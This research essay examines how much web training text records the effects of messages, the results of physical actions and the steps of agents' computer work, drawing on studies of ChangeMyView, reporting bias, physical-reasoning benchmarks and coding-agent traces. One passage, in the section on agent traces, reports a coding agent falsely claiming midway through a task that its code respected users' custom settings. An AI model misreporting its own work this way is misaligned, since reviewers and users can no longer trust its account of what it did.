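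The filters that run after extraction keep or discard whole documents, so a comment is kept only if its page is. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl and found signs of a comment system on 3.4% of them. (Wettig and colleagues' figure of 8.3% isn't directly comparable, because it is a share of tokens after cleaning and includes whole forums.) Of the pages whose natural comments survived extraction, 7.2% also passed the filters. That share is low partly because one filter removes pages that aren't in English. For the test comments, 28.8% of pages passed the rule-based checks and 47.1% of the remaining English pages passed the quality check, so about 14% of English pages would pass both. Cleaning and removing duplicates left Wettig and colleagues with 12% of their original tokens before they applied any quality filter. The pipelines differ, so the comparison is loose,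 but it gives no sign that filters remove pages with comments more often than other pages.

The choice of extractor also affects which pages pass the filters. When Li and colleagues ran the same crawl through Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText and then applied identical filters, only 39% of the pages that passed did so under more than one extractor. Two developers who apply the same filters to the same crawl can therefore end up with largely different collections of arguments if they use different extractors.

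### Messages without their effects

*Large Content and Behavior Models* (Khandelwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) makes an argument that would refute the claim's first step. It draws on three problems of communication that Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver distinguished in 1949: whether the symbols arrive, whether they convey the intended meaning, and whether that meaning leads the receiver to do what the sender wanted. It argues that language models have made great progress with meaning but very little with effect, because training corpora contain messages and leave out what the receivers did.

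Their main example is a collection of 600,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which developers have used to train open models. A model can learn from it how people write emails, but they say the collection doesn't record whether the recipient opened an email, how long they spent on it or what they replied. They also say that forum posts lose their likes, shares and replies before training begins.

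Clicks, reading times and purchases are missing from training text because they are stored in company databases and never appeared on a public web page for an extractor to keep. Likes and shares are probably mostly missing too. Pages usually show them as a number next to a button, which extractors are designed to remove, though an occasional "14 people found this helpful" must get through.

The objection goes too far on replies. Replies are prose, and the extraction tests and format counts show that a good deal of it survives. Even the Enron collection, which is made up of people's mailboxes, contains plenty of replies, often with the original message quoted underneath. But a corpus can lose the link between a reply and its target. Plain text may not preserve the indentation that shows which comment answers which, so a furious retort can appear six comments below the remark that provoked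 it. The record then contains both the act and the effect but no longer pairs them.

Khandelwal and colleagues added descriptions of receivers' behaviour to training text, and their models became better at predicting that behaviour. Their sample record describes a software tutorial watched by 346,000 people, 2.3% of whom pressed the like button. Writing a comment takes longer than pressing a button, so commenters are presumably an even smaller minority.

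When text omits view and like counts, the most serious loss is the view count, which would indicate how many people read a message without responding. Without it, a thread with thirty replies looks the same whether forty people read it or forty thousand. Losing the like count matters less, because people like what they already agree with, so likes are weak evidence of persuasion.

### Who replies

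People who reply to a message differ from those who only read it, often in whether it persuaded them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people read a post in favour of congestion charging and 100 of them change their minds. Because annoyed readers are more likely to reply, 5% of the unpersuaded do so but only 1% of the persuaded. The thread then shows 45 objections and one concession. Someone judging by the thread would estimate that the post persuaded about 2% of its readers, when it persuaded 10%.

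If the persuaded were the keener ones, with the two rates swapped, the thread would show five concessions and nine objections, a success rate of 36%. The general relation is

$$\frac{P(\text{persuaded} \mid \text{replied})}{P(\text{unpersuaded} \mid \text{replied})} = \frac{P(\text{persuaded})}{P(\text{unpersuaded})} \times \frac{r_p}{r_u}$$

where $r_p$ is the share of persuaded readers who reply and $r_u$ is the share of unpersuaded readers who do. A thread gives an estimate of the left-hand side. Working back to how many readers the message persuaded requires the ratio of the two reply rates, and nothing in the thread reveals it.

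The ratio of replies to people persuaded surely depends on the message. An insulting post enrages people who would otherwise have stayed quiet, while a patient, well-evidenced one may convince many readers who see no reason to reply. If the ratio were the same for every message, a model could learn from replies which messages persuade better than others, even without learning how many people each one persuaded. When the ratio varies, a model could predict very accurately which messages provoke replies and still be poor at predicting which ones change minds.

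The quiz experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues avoided this problem because every quiz taker had to answer, including those the persuader didn't sway. Ordinary web text doesn't include a response from every reader.

### A forum that records changed minds

ChangeMyView is probably the closest thing to a record of who was persuaded. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion, explain their reasons and invite others to change their minds. When a comment changes the poster's view, even slightly, the poster replies with a delta, a symbol for change, and explains what was persuasive. The thread then holds a complete record of the original opinion, the comment and the effect the poster attributes to it. All of this is text, so it can survive even if the page's like and view counts are lost.

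Reddit's ChangeMyView forum also preserves failed arguments, which are nearly as useful as the successful ones. *Winning Arguments* (Tan et al., 2016) compared comments that earned a delta, the mark users give when a comment changes their view, with similar comments on the same post that didn't. On ordinary forums, it is hard for a learner to tell whether an argument failed or persuaded readers who never said so.

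But deltas are scarce even on this forum, which exists to record changed minds and where users are expected under the rules to report them. Tan and colleagues collected about 18,000 discussions containing about 1.1 million posts and comments, or roughly 60 per discussion. If every original poster had awarded one delta, about one comment in sixty would have earned one, and many posters award none. Elsewhere, a person who concedes at all usually does so with a "fair enough" somewhere in the middle of a thread.

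ChangeMyView also has selection problems. Its posters volunteer to have their opinions challenged, which most people don't do, and they presumably choose opinions they are willing to give up. A delta records only that the original poster, or occasionally another commenter, was persuaded, so it doesn't show whether silent readers found the same comment convincing.

A delta also records only a change of mind that happens within hours or days. Someone who awards one and drifts back to the old view within a month has no reason to return and cancel it. A reader who starts thinking because of the thread and votes differently two years later won't come back to report that either. People do write about lasting changes in memoirs and blog posts with titles like "Why I stopped eating meat". These accounts describe real outcomes, but the writer is reconstructing the cause from memory, the original message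 is usually missing, and people whose views stayed the same don't write them.

The web rarely shows a particular person being persuaded, but a model may still learn from it fairly well what tends to persuade people. It contains fundraising manuals, rhetoric textbooks, marketers' reports on which email subject lines sold more, and academic papers on randomised trials. The trials also measure effects on people who would never have written a reply. If models do learn about persuasion this way, the first step of the argument holds partly because of condensed, second-hand text. The same kind of text weakens the second step, because tutorials and manuals describe the consequences of physical and agentic actions much as marketing textbooks describe persuasion.

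### Can a model infer beliefs from ordinary reactions?

A model might be able to work out what people believe from how they react, without their stating it. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten open models, training the finished models a little further on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. All the reactions in a training set came from the same belief about oneself: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. Words that name a belief occurred in at most 1.2% of the reactions.

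The models then took a questionnaire written by clinicians, which offered six replies to each situation, one for each belief. On parts that didn't resemble the training material, such as how to cope with a setback or explain one, the models picked the reply matching their trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. Training on emotionally neutral reactions to the same events didn't produce this shift. When Wu and colleagues trained a model only on the half of the sentences from which the belief was hardest to infer, the effect was somewhat smaller but carried over to the rest of the questionnaire just as well.

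This is good evidence that a language model can pick up an unstated belief from the reactions it produces, but weaker evidence that models recover people's beliefs from forum threads. Wu and colleagues wrote their data specifically so that every line reflected one belief. When they replaced some of the reactions with ones that came from a second belief, the first stood out less, and a real thread may contain thirty beliefs. The models' own judgements also shifted towards the belief, which is different from keeping track of who holds it, as persuading a particular person requires. In some versions of the training text, the reactions were presented as the thoughts of a man called Sam, and the shift was smaller but still present. But judgements about Jordan, who never appeared in the training text, moved about as much as judgements about Sam.

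The experiment also included no examples of a message changing someone's belief. Each belief stayed fixed throughout, so the models could learn how a person with a given belief reacts to a late bus but not what would change that person's mind.

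## How much does text say about what actions do to physical things?

Hardly anyone writes down the results of ordinary physical acts, so text contains little about most of them and overrepresents unusual ones. Language models have still learned far more about the physical world than this shortage of direct records would suggest. Current models can usually predict what sort of thing will happen, but they are much worse at estimating how much, how far or how likely.

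### Why people leave out the obvious

The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people in conversation try to say as much as the listener needs and no more, which he called the maxim of quantity. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, applied the maxim to the text that computers learn from. In one of their examples, nobody writes "I paid for the book and then I owned it", because the reader can infer the second half. The result of an action is more likely to be stated when it is uncertain. A writer might well say "I crashed my car. It was totalled", since a crash could also leave just a dent. Writers also prefer to talk about what is interesting. Together these habits produce reporting bias, the tendency to mention the unusual and leave out the obvious.

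Gordon and Van Durme demonstrated the bias with phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006. "Murdered" occurred 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times. "Was late" was about 15 times as common as "was on time". In the United States that year, motorcycles crashed 101,474 times and planes 83 times, but phrases for plane crashes were more than twice as common as phrases for motorcycle crashes. That comes to about 2.7 mentions per motorcycle crash and 7,300 per plane crash. (The text also covers crashes in other years and countries, so these rates are very rough, but the difference between them is enormous.)

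Reporting bias affects a language model more than it affects a human reader. People write for readers who have been dropping and spilling things since they were babies, so they leave out what those readers already know. A model has none of this knowledge at the start of training, and would learn a good deal from sentences too obvious to be worth writing for people.

### A salad dressing, line by line

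Tutorials make up a few per cent of cleaned web text. Instructions like these mostly name actions and leave the reader to work out the effects, though they ought to be the best everyday source on physical results. To find out how much instructions leave out, Tandon, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2020), in *A Dataset for Tracking Entities in Open Domain Procedural Text*, paid people to read how-to articles from WikiHow and write down what changed at each step. Each entry in the dataset, OpenPI, names a thing, one of its attributes, and that attribute's value before and after the step.

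The table shows three steps from a recipe for apricot dressing. The middle column gives changes the annotators wrote down, and the last column adds a few more that any cook would expect.

| Step | Changes in OpenPI | Further changes |
|---|---|---|
| "Combine apricots, in blender." | The apricots move from the counter to the blender; the ingredients combine; the blender gets heavier | The blades turn; the fruit becomes pulp |
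| "Add oil until dressing thick." | The oil moves from the counter to the blender; the ingredients combine | The oil breaks into droplets; the bottle gets lighter |
| "Stir in the basil." | The basil moves into the blender; the dressing moves to a serving plate; the blender gets lighter | The spoon gets oily; the leaves go limp |

The recipe mentions hardly any of this. It says that the dressing gets thick, but not how fast to pour the oil, which can determine whether it thickens at all. The annotators had to guess too. In the last step, one of them seems to have assumed that the dressing was already on a plate, which the recipe doesn't mention there.

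Across 810 articles, annotators who saw only the text recorded 3.8 changes per step. Those who also saw the article's pictures recorded 4.3, because some changes, such as a cut potato turning grey, are easier to see than to think of. The text did not mention 40% of the things that changed. Two thirds of these were things the writer took for granted, such as containers, work surfaces and kitchen tools. All these figures are approximate. *OpenPI-C* (Wu, Li and Ji, 2023) reports errors in the dataset at the level of whole procedures, single steps and single changes, and provides a cleaner version.

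Writers also leave out results when explaining how something works. For *Tracking State Changes in Procedural Text* (2018), Dalvi Mishra, Huang and colleagues collected 488 short paragraphs about processes such as photosynthesis and recorded where everything was after each sentence. In one paragraph, water flows to the leaf, light and carbon dioxide enter the leaf, the three combine into a mixture, and the mixture forms sugar. No sentence says that the sugar is in the leaf, so a reader has to infer it by keeping track of where the ingredients were when they combined. In 30% of cases in this dataset, called ProPara, the sentence describing a change did not say where the thing ended up.

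People can recover most of what such paragraphs omit. The best annotators answered about 80% of the questions about what changed, when and where, compared with 45% for the best model of 2018. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 100 of that model's errors, and 37 involved things whose creation or destruction the text only implied. In one paragraph, for example, fuel goes into a generator, but the reader has to infer that the generator uses it up.

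Tandon and colleagues also tested COMET, a program that predicts the effects of everyday events and was trained mostly on social effects. They gave it a sentence about cans that are tied together and transported to a recycling centre, and its predictions included somebody getting arrested. Only one of its 45 predictions was even partly right. This is a single sentence and a small, old model, but it is the kind of mistake to expect if models learn whichever effects their training data records.

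### Small models copied the bias and larger ones partly overcame it

Early language models exaggerated rare events. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, compared how often various things happen to people with the scores that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 gave to the matching verbs. The models were more accurate than raw word counts for some frequent acts, such as blinking and eating. Overall, though, they were less accurate than the counts, and they overrated rare events such as dying even more than the text did. When asked for the result of a man turning on a tap, one version of GPT-2 continued with "the fire broke out". A larger version wrote that the man's blood sprayed everywhere, although with other settings it also gave sensible answers about running water.

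Colour is easier to test because people largely agree on it. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked people how often each of 521 common objects has each of 11 colours, then compared their answers with text. In Google's scanned books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". A colour word came before the object's name 5.6% of the time for objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20.3% of the time for objects that can be any colour, such as shirts. So writers name an object's colour less often when it is predictable. The language model RoBERTa chose the right colour for 42.9% of the single-colour objects. Picking the colour word that most often precedes each object's name in the books would have been right for 43.9%.

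Much larger models did far better on the same objects. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that the largest GPT-3 model chose the right colour for 82.3% of them and Google's PaLM for 80.8%, after seeing five example answers. As GPT-3 models increased in size, their answers agreed more and more with people's judgments, while agreement with the word counts levelled off. Memorising which colour words stand next to which nouns therefore can't explain the improvement. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the larger models may instead have memorised longer passages that state the colour. Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, had found no benefit from size for properties such as colour, shape and material, but the models they tested were hundreds of times smaller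 than the largest GPT-3.

Results of actions are probably harder to learn than colours. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that learn from captioned pictures, points out that black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so a model can apply what it learns from one to the other, while "before a game" and "before an exam" describe scenes that look nothing alike. Someone captioning a photo of a boy throwing a ball is also unlikely to add that the ball will fall. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only about 0.2% of captions in LAION, a huge web collection, express a relation in time that is visible in the picture. Making the models larger or adding more captions did not teach them such relations, but captions written to special instructions helped. Language models may do better, because ordinary text mentions what comes before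 and after much more often than captions do.

Models trained on text also seem to learn what is possible better than what is likely. In *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues tested models trained only to predict text. Depending on the model, sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" scored higher than impossible versions such as "The laptop bought the teacher" in 93% to 98% of pairs. When the second version was merely unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", the rate fell to between 74% and 84%. People scored 100% on the first kind of pair and 95% on the second. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but even one with 30 billion parameters did worse than people.

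However, this result doesn't show that models are especially weak on physical events. The harder pairs all describe two people or animals interacting, and many of the events are social, such as tutoring or arresting somebody. If text left only physical results unclear, models should have found these pairs easy.

### Few mentions can still teach a lot

A person takes about 20,000 breaths a day, so 725,034 uses of "breathed" in a trillion words record almost none of the breathing people do, but they are more than enough to teach a model that people breathe. How many events text records is a separate question from how much a model can infer from the text, and people arguing about the poverty of text often confuse the two.

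Much of what a model can infer comes from sentences about something else. Gordon and Van Durme give the example "Both my legs hurt", which presupposes that people have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" shows that the writer expected it to break. Gordon and Schubert used simple textual patterns to learn how often people do ordinary things, such as sleeping or eating a sandwich.

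Weak hints can add up to strong evidence. Suppose each indirect mention of dropped glasses is only 10% more probable if glasses usually break than if they usually survive. A hundred independent mentions then favour "usually break" by a factor of $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000 to one. But the model has to understand the hints. When Shwartz and Choi added "but it didn't" sentences to a test of cause and effect, their models usually did worse because they handled negation badly. For example, a model might find it plausible that a cook ran out of onions but, surprisingly, did not have watering eyes.

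More hints about what an action does don't help if they are all biased in the same direction. Suppose half of all dropped glasses break, and people write about one in 100 of those that break but only one in 1,000 of those that survive. Text then records ten breakages for every survival. A thread is distorted in the same way when annoyed readers reply more often than persuaded ones. Another trillion words would make the estimate more precise but leave it just as wrong, unless some writers reported how often dropped glasses break in general.

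But reporting bias can't produce true accounts of things that never happen, such as a dropped glass turning into a bird. Biased text can therefore separate possible events from impossible ones quite clearly, even when it badly misrepresents how likely the possible ones are. This may be part of why the models that Kauf and colleagues tested were so much better at spotting impossible events than unlikely ones.

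### What current models get wrong

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) is probably the best recent test of physical prediction. A model gets a drawing in which pushing a ball will set off a chain of falls, swings and toppling dominoes, and has to predict which people in it will die. Each scene is paired with another that differs slightly in one quantity, such as the width of a counterweight, and this difference decides whether one particular person survives. A model that gives the same answer for both scenes is therefore right about that person exactly half the time.

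Without help, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-6.1-Sol were right about that person in 75% of scenes, and four Claude models were right in 57% to 61%. The Claude models usually described a plausible chain reaction and often gave the same answer to both scenes in a pair.

When Ferrara gave three of the Claude models the exact coordinates of everything as text, they were right in 60% to 64% of scenes, compared with 57% to 59% when they worked from drawings. The deficit persists in text-only tasks, so misreading the pictures explains little of it.

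Writing out the calculation that decides the outcome, with the numbers it needs, raised the same three models' scores to between 79% and 91%. Pointing them to the deciding step without the calculation generally helped much less. Part of the improvement came from new information, because a still picture can't show the speeds that some calculations require. But other calculations need only simple mechanics, and textbooks often explain levers and falling bodies. A lack of written records can't explain why a model that can describe how a seesaw works doesn't compare the weights on its two sides. Ferrara didn't test people, who might also find some of these scenes difficult.

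Other tests of physical reasoning from images give mixed results. In *PhysicsMind* (2026), GPT-5 correctly answered 70% of questions about centres of mass and balanced levers, and the tested models' scores ranged from 25% to 85%. *InPhyRe Discovers* (2025) reports that models that take both text and images struggle to apply physical laws and rely too heavily on the text.

Video adds a different problem, because a camera can't record everything a hand feels. For *TouchBench*, Zeng, Kou and colleagues (2026) filmed people handling everyday objects while wearing a glove full of pressure sensors. Four models, including Claude Opus 5, compared pairs of clips and answered questions such as which bottle held more liquid. They averaged 66.4% when the answer was visible and 49.8% when it was hidden, for example inside an opaque bottle, where guessing would give 50%. A person watching the same clips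 would presumably struggle with the hidden properties too, so the low score mostly reflects missing information rather than poor reasoning.

Zeng and colleagues then summarised the glove's readings in a line of text. The average on hidden properties rose to 62.9% when this text was added to the video, and was 68.7% with the text alone. So models can use information about forces if someone measures them and writes them down. None of these tests had a model control a robot, so they don't show how much larger the deficit is when a model has to move things itself.

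### Force, timing and correction

Some physical knowledge may never be available from ordinary text, however much of it there is. Text often records targets, such as how tight a bolt should be in a repair manual or how long to bake the bread in a recipe. It rarely records the movements that reach the target, such as how the fingers tighten when a wet glass starts to slip. People make such corrections in a fraction of a second, mostly without noticing, so they couldn't describe them accurately.

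The glove's readings show how much text can leave out. It has 137 channels and takes about 98 readings per second from each, so a five-second clip of opening a bottle produces about 67,000 readings, where a how-to article would say "open the bottle". Zeng and colleagues reduced each clip to 34 statistics, which was enough to help a model judge whether a bottle was full. Controlling a hand would require more than a summary of what it did, because the next correction depends on what the fingers feel at that moment.

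### Failed experiments and safe landings

A few kinds of text record physical results in detail. An air accident report may use flight recorder data to reconstruct, second by second, what the crew did and how the aircraft responded. A laboratory protocol gives amounts, temperatures and times, and sometimes describes what the researcher should see if a step has worked, such as a liquid turning blue.

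Accident reports and scientific papers are selective in opposite directions. Investigators write long reports about flights that went wrong, but seldom write about the many flights on which a pilot made the same mistake and landed safely. Scientific journals mainly publish experiments that worked, so most failures stay in notebooks. People favour success in everyday writing too. Gordon and Van Durme found "won the race" 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have at least as many losers as winners.

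When failures go unpublished, readers learn which conditions work but not how much those conditions can vary. Suppose a chemist tries a reaction at twenty temperatures, gets a good yield at one and publishes only that one. Somebody who follows the paper can repeat the success, but if their product comes out brown and sticky, the paper doesn't help them tell whether the flask was too hot or too cold. Arguments are better documented, at least on the ChangeMyView forum, where comments that failed to persuade appear alongside the one that succeeded. DominoBench provides a similar contrast for physical events by pairing nearly identical scenes that have opposite results, but published text seldom includes such pairs.

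## How much text records an agent's work step by step?

Public text records many results of computer work but few of the steps that led to them. A full action trace lists each action and the observation that followed it, such as an error message or the contents of a file. Hardly any text that people write has this form, although programmers leave fragments of such traces in several places. Developers of language models now run agents to produce complete traces.

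### What programmers leave behind

Most software projects keep their code in a repository, a folder with a history of saved changes called commits. A commit shows which lines changed, who changed them and when, with a short message that is supposed to explain why. *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026) gives the example of matplotlib, a charting library whose public history contains tens of thousands of changes over nearly two decades. According to *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (2026), the archive Software Heritage holds code and development history from more than 443 million repositories.

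A commit doesn't record the steps a programmer took since the previous one. *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education* (2026) points out that the commit history is an incomplete record shaped by people's habits. Some programmers commit every few minutes, for example, and others once a day. A commit also doesn't usually include what the computer did when somebody ran the new code.

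Developers have still trained models on many commits. *OctoPack* (2023) started from an archive of more than 145 million commits, and *Seed-Coder* (2025) turned 74 million into about 100 billion tokens of pretraining text. In each *Seed-Coder* example, the model gets the commit message and some of the surrounding code, and must predict the change. This can teach it which edit fits an intention, but not what happens after the edit.

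A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits into a project. It often includes discussion, so it can show a first version, a reviewer's objection and a second version. To build a large open collection of code, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, found about 300 million pull requests and kept 3.3 million. They discarded any that nobody had approved or merged, which removed many failed attempts. For ordinary source files, they kept only the latest version.

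Build and test logs consist almost entirely of observations, but *TraceCoder* (2026) notes that a plain log loses the link between a failure and the code somebody wrote in response. Few logs reach training text. Lozhkov and colleagues kept plain text files only if they had names like "readme", "notes" or "requirements", so they would have excluded a file called "test-results".

Notebooks, which data analysts use, can hold dozens of actions in one document, each followed by its output. But rerunning a piece of code replaces its output, so the reader usually sees only the last run. Lozhkov and colleagues kept outputs in one set of 4.6 million notebooks, though they merged consecutive pieces of code and kept only the last output from each merged group. The company Reflection removed all notebook outputs from the pretraining text for its open model Beam, according to the *Beam Model Technical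 Report* (2026).

Terminal recordings come closest to complete action traces, because they preserve typed commands and the computer's output in order. For *TerminalWorld*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 80,870 recordings posted on the website asciinema. If each were 5,000 tokens long, which is only a guess, the collection would total 0.4 billion tokens. The recordings don't include the person's goal, the machine's starting state or a test of success. Chu and colleagues kept 9,492 of them after filtering, and could reconstruct a working environment and reliable tests for 1,530. Most of the recordings are planned demonstrations, so people presumably made their mistakes before recording. To get clean solutions, Chu and colleagues deleted the typos and failed attempts that remained.

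Offices publish even less of their work. Meeting minutes typically record that somebody agreed to ask a supplier for a discount and, a month later, that the supplier gave one, but not the phone calls in between.

The next table shows how much of each kind went into the training text for the largest StarCoder2 model, a code model from 2024. An issue is a bug report or feature request with the discussion below it, and Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site for programmers.

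| Kind of text | Tokens (billions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Source files, latest version only | 775.5 | 84.9% |
| Pull requests | 19.5 | 2.1% |
| Notebooks with outputs | 14.7 | 1.6% |
| Issues | 11.1 | 1.2% |
| Stack Overflow | 10.3 | 1.1% |

The last four rows add up to 55.6 billion tokens, about 6% of a collection that is mostly code. General web text contains far more conversation. Beam's pretraining text includes 5.5 trillion distinct tokens of English web pages. If comment sections and forums made up 8.3% of those tokens, as Wettig and colleagues found for cleaned web text, they would come to about 460 billion, or eight times the total of the four rows. The true ratio could be much lower, because Lozhkov and colleagues used only a small fraction of the available pull requests.

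### Six failed attempts and one commit

Even a well-kept repository leaves out most of what an agent would need to learn from. In an invented example, a shop in New York stores order times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is five hours ahead of New York in winter and four in summer. A customer who orders at 11:30 p.m. on 3 February therefore gets an invoice dated 4 February. The programmer fixing this writes two tests, one for that order and one for an order at 12:30 a.m. on 10 July.

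| Attempt | Change to the program | What the computer returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subtract five hours from the stored time | February passes, July is a day early |
| 2 | Subtract four hours instead | July passes, February is a day late |
| 3 | Subtract five hours from November to March, four otherwise | Both pass, but an older test for 20 March fails |
| 4 | Convert the time to the zone "America/NewYork" | Error: no such time zone |
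| 5 | Correct the name to "America/New_York" | February fails, because the program assumes the stored time is local |
| 6 | Mark the stored time as UTC before converting it | All dates are right, but refunds crash because they have no order time |
| 7 | Do the same, but skip refunds | All tests pass |

The repository then gains one commit, with the message "Fix invoice date for late orders", a few changed lines and the two new tests. From this, a model could learn how to convert times correctly. It couldn't learn what to do when the February test passes and the July one fails, which is the situation an agent is in after its first attempt. Even the final success is only implied, since the commit doesn't include the test results. (Some of the lost lessons will be in blog posts about time zones, a subject on which programmers write with real bitterness.)

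*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the full trace of a coding agent as the user's request, then a series of rounds, then a closing message. In each round, the agent explains itself, takes an action such as an edit or a test run, and gets back an observation. A commit contains the net result of the edits and perhaps a version of the closing message, but none of the observations.

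Luo and colleagues also tested whether the dropped material helps someone check the code. Three coding agents attempted 113 programming tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed their solutions. With only the final change and the repository, it found 23.0% of the problems on a reference list, which a model had compiled by comparing each solution with a known good one. With the full trace as well, it found 25.9%, although the trace helped in only four of the six set-ups. Reorganising the trace to link the agent's claims to evidence raised the figure to 30.4%. In one case, the agent wrote midway through that its new code would respect users' custom settings. The reviewer tested this claim and found it was false, although nothing looked wrong in the output.

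The trace therefore contains useful information that the finished code lacks, but also a lot of clutter. A simpler version based on the agent's messages did better than the full trace, at 29.0%, so much of the value for a reviewer may come from knowing what the agent was trying to do.

### Rebuilt traces and real ones

*daVinci-Dev* (January 2026) allows a rough comparison between the form of an agent's work and the feedback the agent gets. It describes two kinds of training data made from GitHub pull requests and used in mid-training, before any post-training.

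The first kind is a trace rebuilt from history. The developers showed the original contents of the files that a pull request had changed, as if an agent had just found and opened them. They then showed the edits in commit order. A language model added a summary and rewrote uninformative commit messages such as "fix", to stand in for the agent's reasoning. About ten million pull requests, with some overlap, yielded 68.6 billion tokens, of which 41.9 billion came from a set of Python projects.

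These rebuilt traces include no output from running the code. They contain mistaken steps only where a programmer committed them. Because the developers worked backwards from the finished change, the imaginary agent always opens the right files immediately.

For the second kind, the developers set up working copies of repositories with their tests and had an agent attempt real tasks, up to four times each. The agent ran on GLM-4.6, a capable open model. The traces include its commands and everything the computer returned. The final code passed the tests in 18,500 traces and failed in 55,500. The developers kept both groups, which total 3.1 billion tokens, and repeated the successful runs three times during mid-training.

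They then tested two sizes of Qwen2.5, an older open model, on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues from Python projects. Some versions were also fine-tuned, either on the 0.7 billion tokens of successful runs or on a public set of other agents' runs totaling 0.11 billion tokens.

| Mid-training data | Fine-tuning data | 32 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
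| Real runs | None | 43.7% | 47.1% |
| Real runs and Python pull requests | None | 49.9% | 54.8% |
| None | Public runs | 34.8% | 38.0% |
| All pull requests | Public runs | 39.5% | 46.4% |
| None | Successful runs | 53.0% | 56.6% |
| Python pull requests | Successful runs | 52.9% | 56.5% |
| All pull requests | Successful runs | 54.1% | 58.2% |
| Real runs and Python pull requests | Successful runs | 53.6% | 57.8% |
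| Real runs and all pull requests | Successful runs | 56.1% | 58.5% |

Rebuilt traces helped most when real ones were scarce. Training the larger model on them before fine-tuning added 8.4 points when the fine-tuning used the small public set, but only 1.6 when it used the successful runs. With the successful runs, the 41.9 billion tokens of Python pull requests alone added nothing. Adding real runs to all the pull requests in mid-training gave another 0.3 points for the larger model and 2.0 for the smaller one.

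In the table, fine-tuning on 0.7 billion tokens of successful runs brought the larger model to within two points of the best result without any mid-training. Real runs were therefore far more useful per token than rebuilt ones. *daVinci-Dev* concludes that the scale and diversity of the pull requests mattered most, but the table seems to justify emphasizing this difference instead.

Feedback from the computer may not have made the difference. The real runs came from GLM-4.6, a stronger model, so Qwen2.5 may have gained by imitating that model's choices. The runs also taught Qwen2.5 the format of an agent's commands, and the developers found that models could work as agents without fine-tuning only if mid-training had included real runs. Fine-tuning trained the models to choose actions in light of the tokens that the computer returned, but not to predict those tokens.

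The order of events within a pull request seems to matter. Kimi-Dev, an earlier open model, learned to find files and edit them in separate exercises. It needed about 150 billion tokens of mid-training to roughly match the 46% that *daVinci-Dev* reached with 68.6 billion tokens and the same kind of fine-tuning. All these results come from one family of models and one benchmark.

The great advantage of rebuilt traces is their supply. *daVinci-Dev* estimates that GitHub has about 300 million pull requests, while an automated system for turning pull requests into tasks with working tests had produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories.

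### Help threads report what computers did

Issues and help threads record the effects of both words and actions, so they don't fit in just one category. A reply such as "tried that, now it won't boot" describes what an action did to a computer. It also shows that the person acted on an earlier message, which is better evidence of the message's influence than most replies give.

Such threads may be the largest natural record of the results of actions. In the StarCoder2 collection, issues and Stack Overflow together contain 21.3 billion tokens, slightly more than the pull requests. Counting all of this text as conversation overstates how much training text is about people's reactions and understates how much is about the results of actions. The same text could make a model better at both answering people and fixing computers, so it can't explain why one ability came before the other.

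People post when they are stuck, so help threads contain many of the failures that commits omit, but they still record only part of the work. The writer has usually made several unsuccessful attempts before posting and mentions only some of them, and quite a few threads end with "never mind, fixed it". The fix may be in a repository that doesn't record the error, with nothing linking it to the thread.

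Cleaning the data removes more of the record. Lozhkov and colleagues cut the middle out of long comments in issues, which is where much of a pasted error log would be. They removed comments by bots, which projects often use to post test results. They also dropped issues with more than ten entries all written by one person, because most of these were of poor quality or the work of bots they had missed. That rule would also remove a programmer's notes on a long struggle with a bug if nobody replied. For Stack Overflow, they shuffled the answers but kept the votes and marked the answer that the questioner had accepted. Acceptance often means that the answer worked.

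### Manufacturing the missing record

Developers now record agents' work themselves instead of depending on what programmers happen to leave behind. They give an agent a task in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no harm, and record everything. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports gathering more than ten million traces and finding public ones noisy and often incomplete. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes a model, CWM, trained on records of Python programs running and of agents working in repositories. Other projects concentrate on making the tasks. In CalibForge, one of several such projects listed in *Tmax* (2026), an agent invents a task from web pages and adjusts the sandbox until the task is barely solvable.

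Beam, an example from late 2026, was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, code and scientific text. The first stage of mid-training added 850 billion tokens, and 45% of that mixture was for coding skills, including work in a terminal. Reflection's developers turned commits into programming tasks and rewrote help threads with accepted answers as self-contained questions. They also built terminal tasks, each with files to work on, a hidden test and a reference solution. They ran each task in a real environment to check that the test failed before they applied the solution and passed afterward.

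Beam then made more than 100 million attempts at nearly a million tasks during four weeks of reinforcement learning, or over 100 attempts per task. The median attempt took about 12 minutes and a few ran for more than six hours, which suggests a total of at least 20 million hours. *Neural Computers* (2026) describes a training set of about 1,100 hours of public terminal recordings. Comparing the two totals overstates Beam's lead, because many of its tasks were mathematics or science problems and much of the time was spent on reasoning, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

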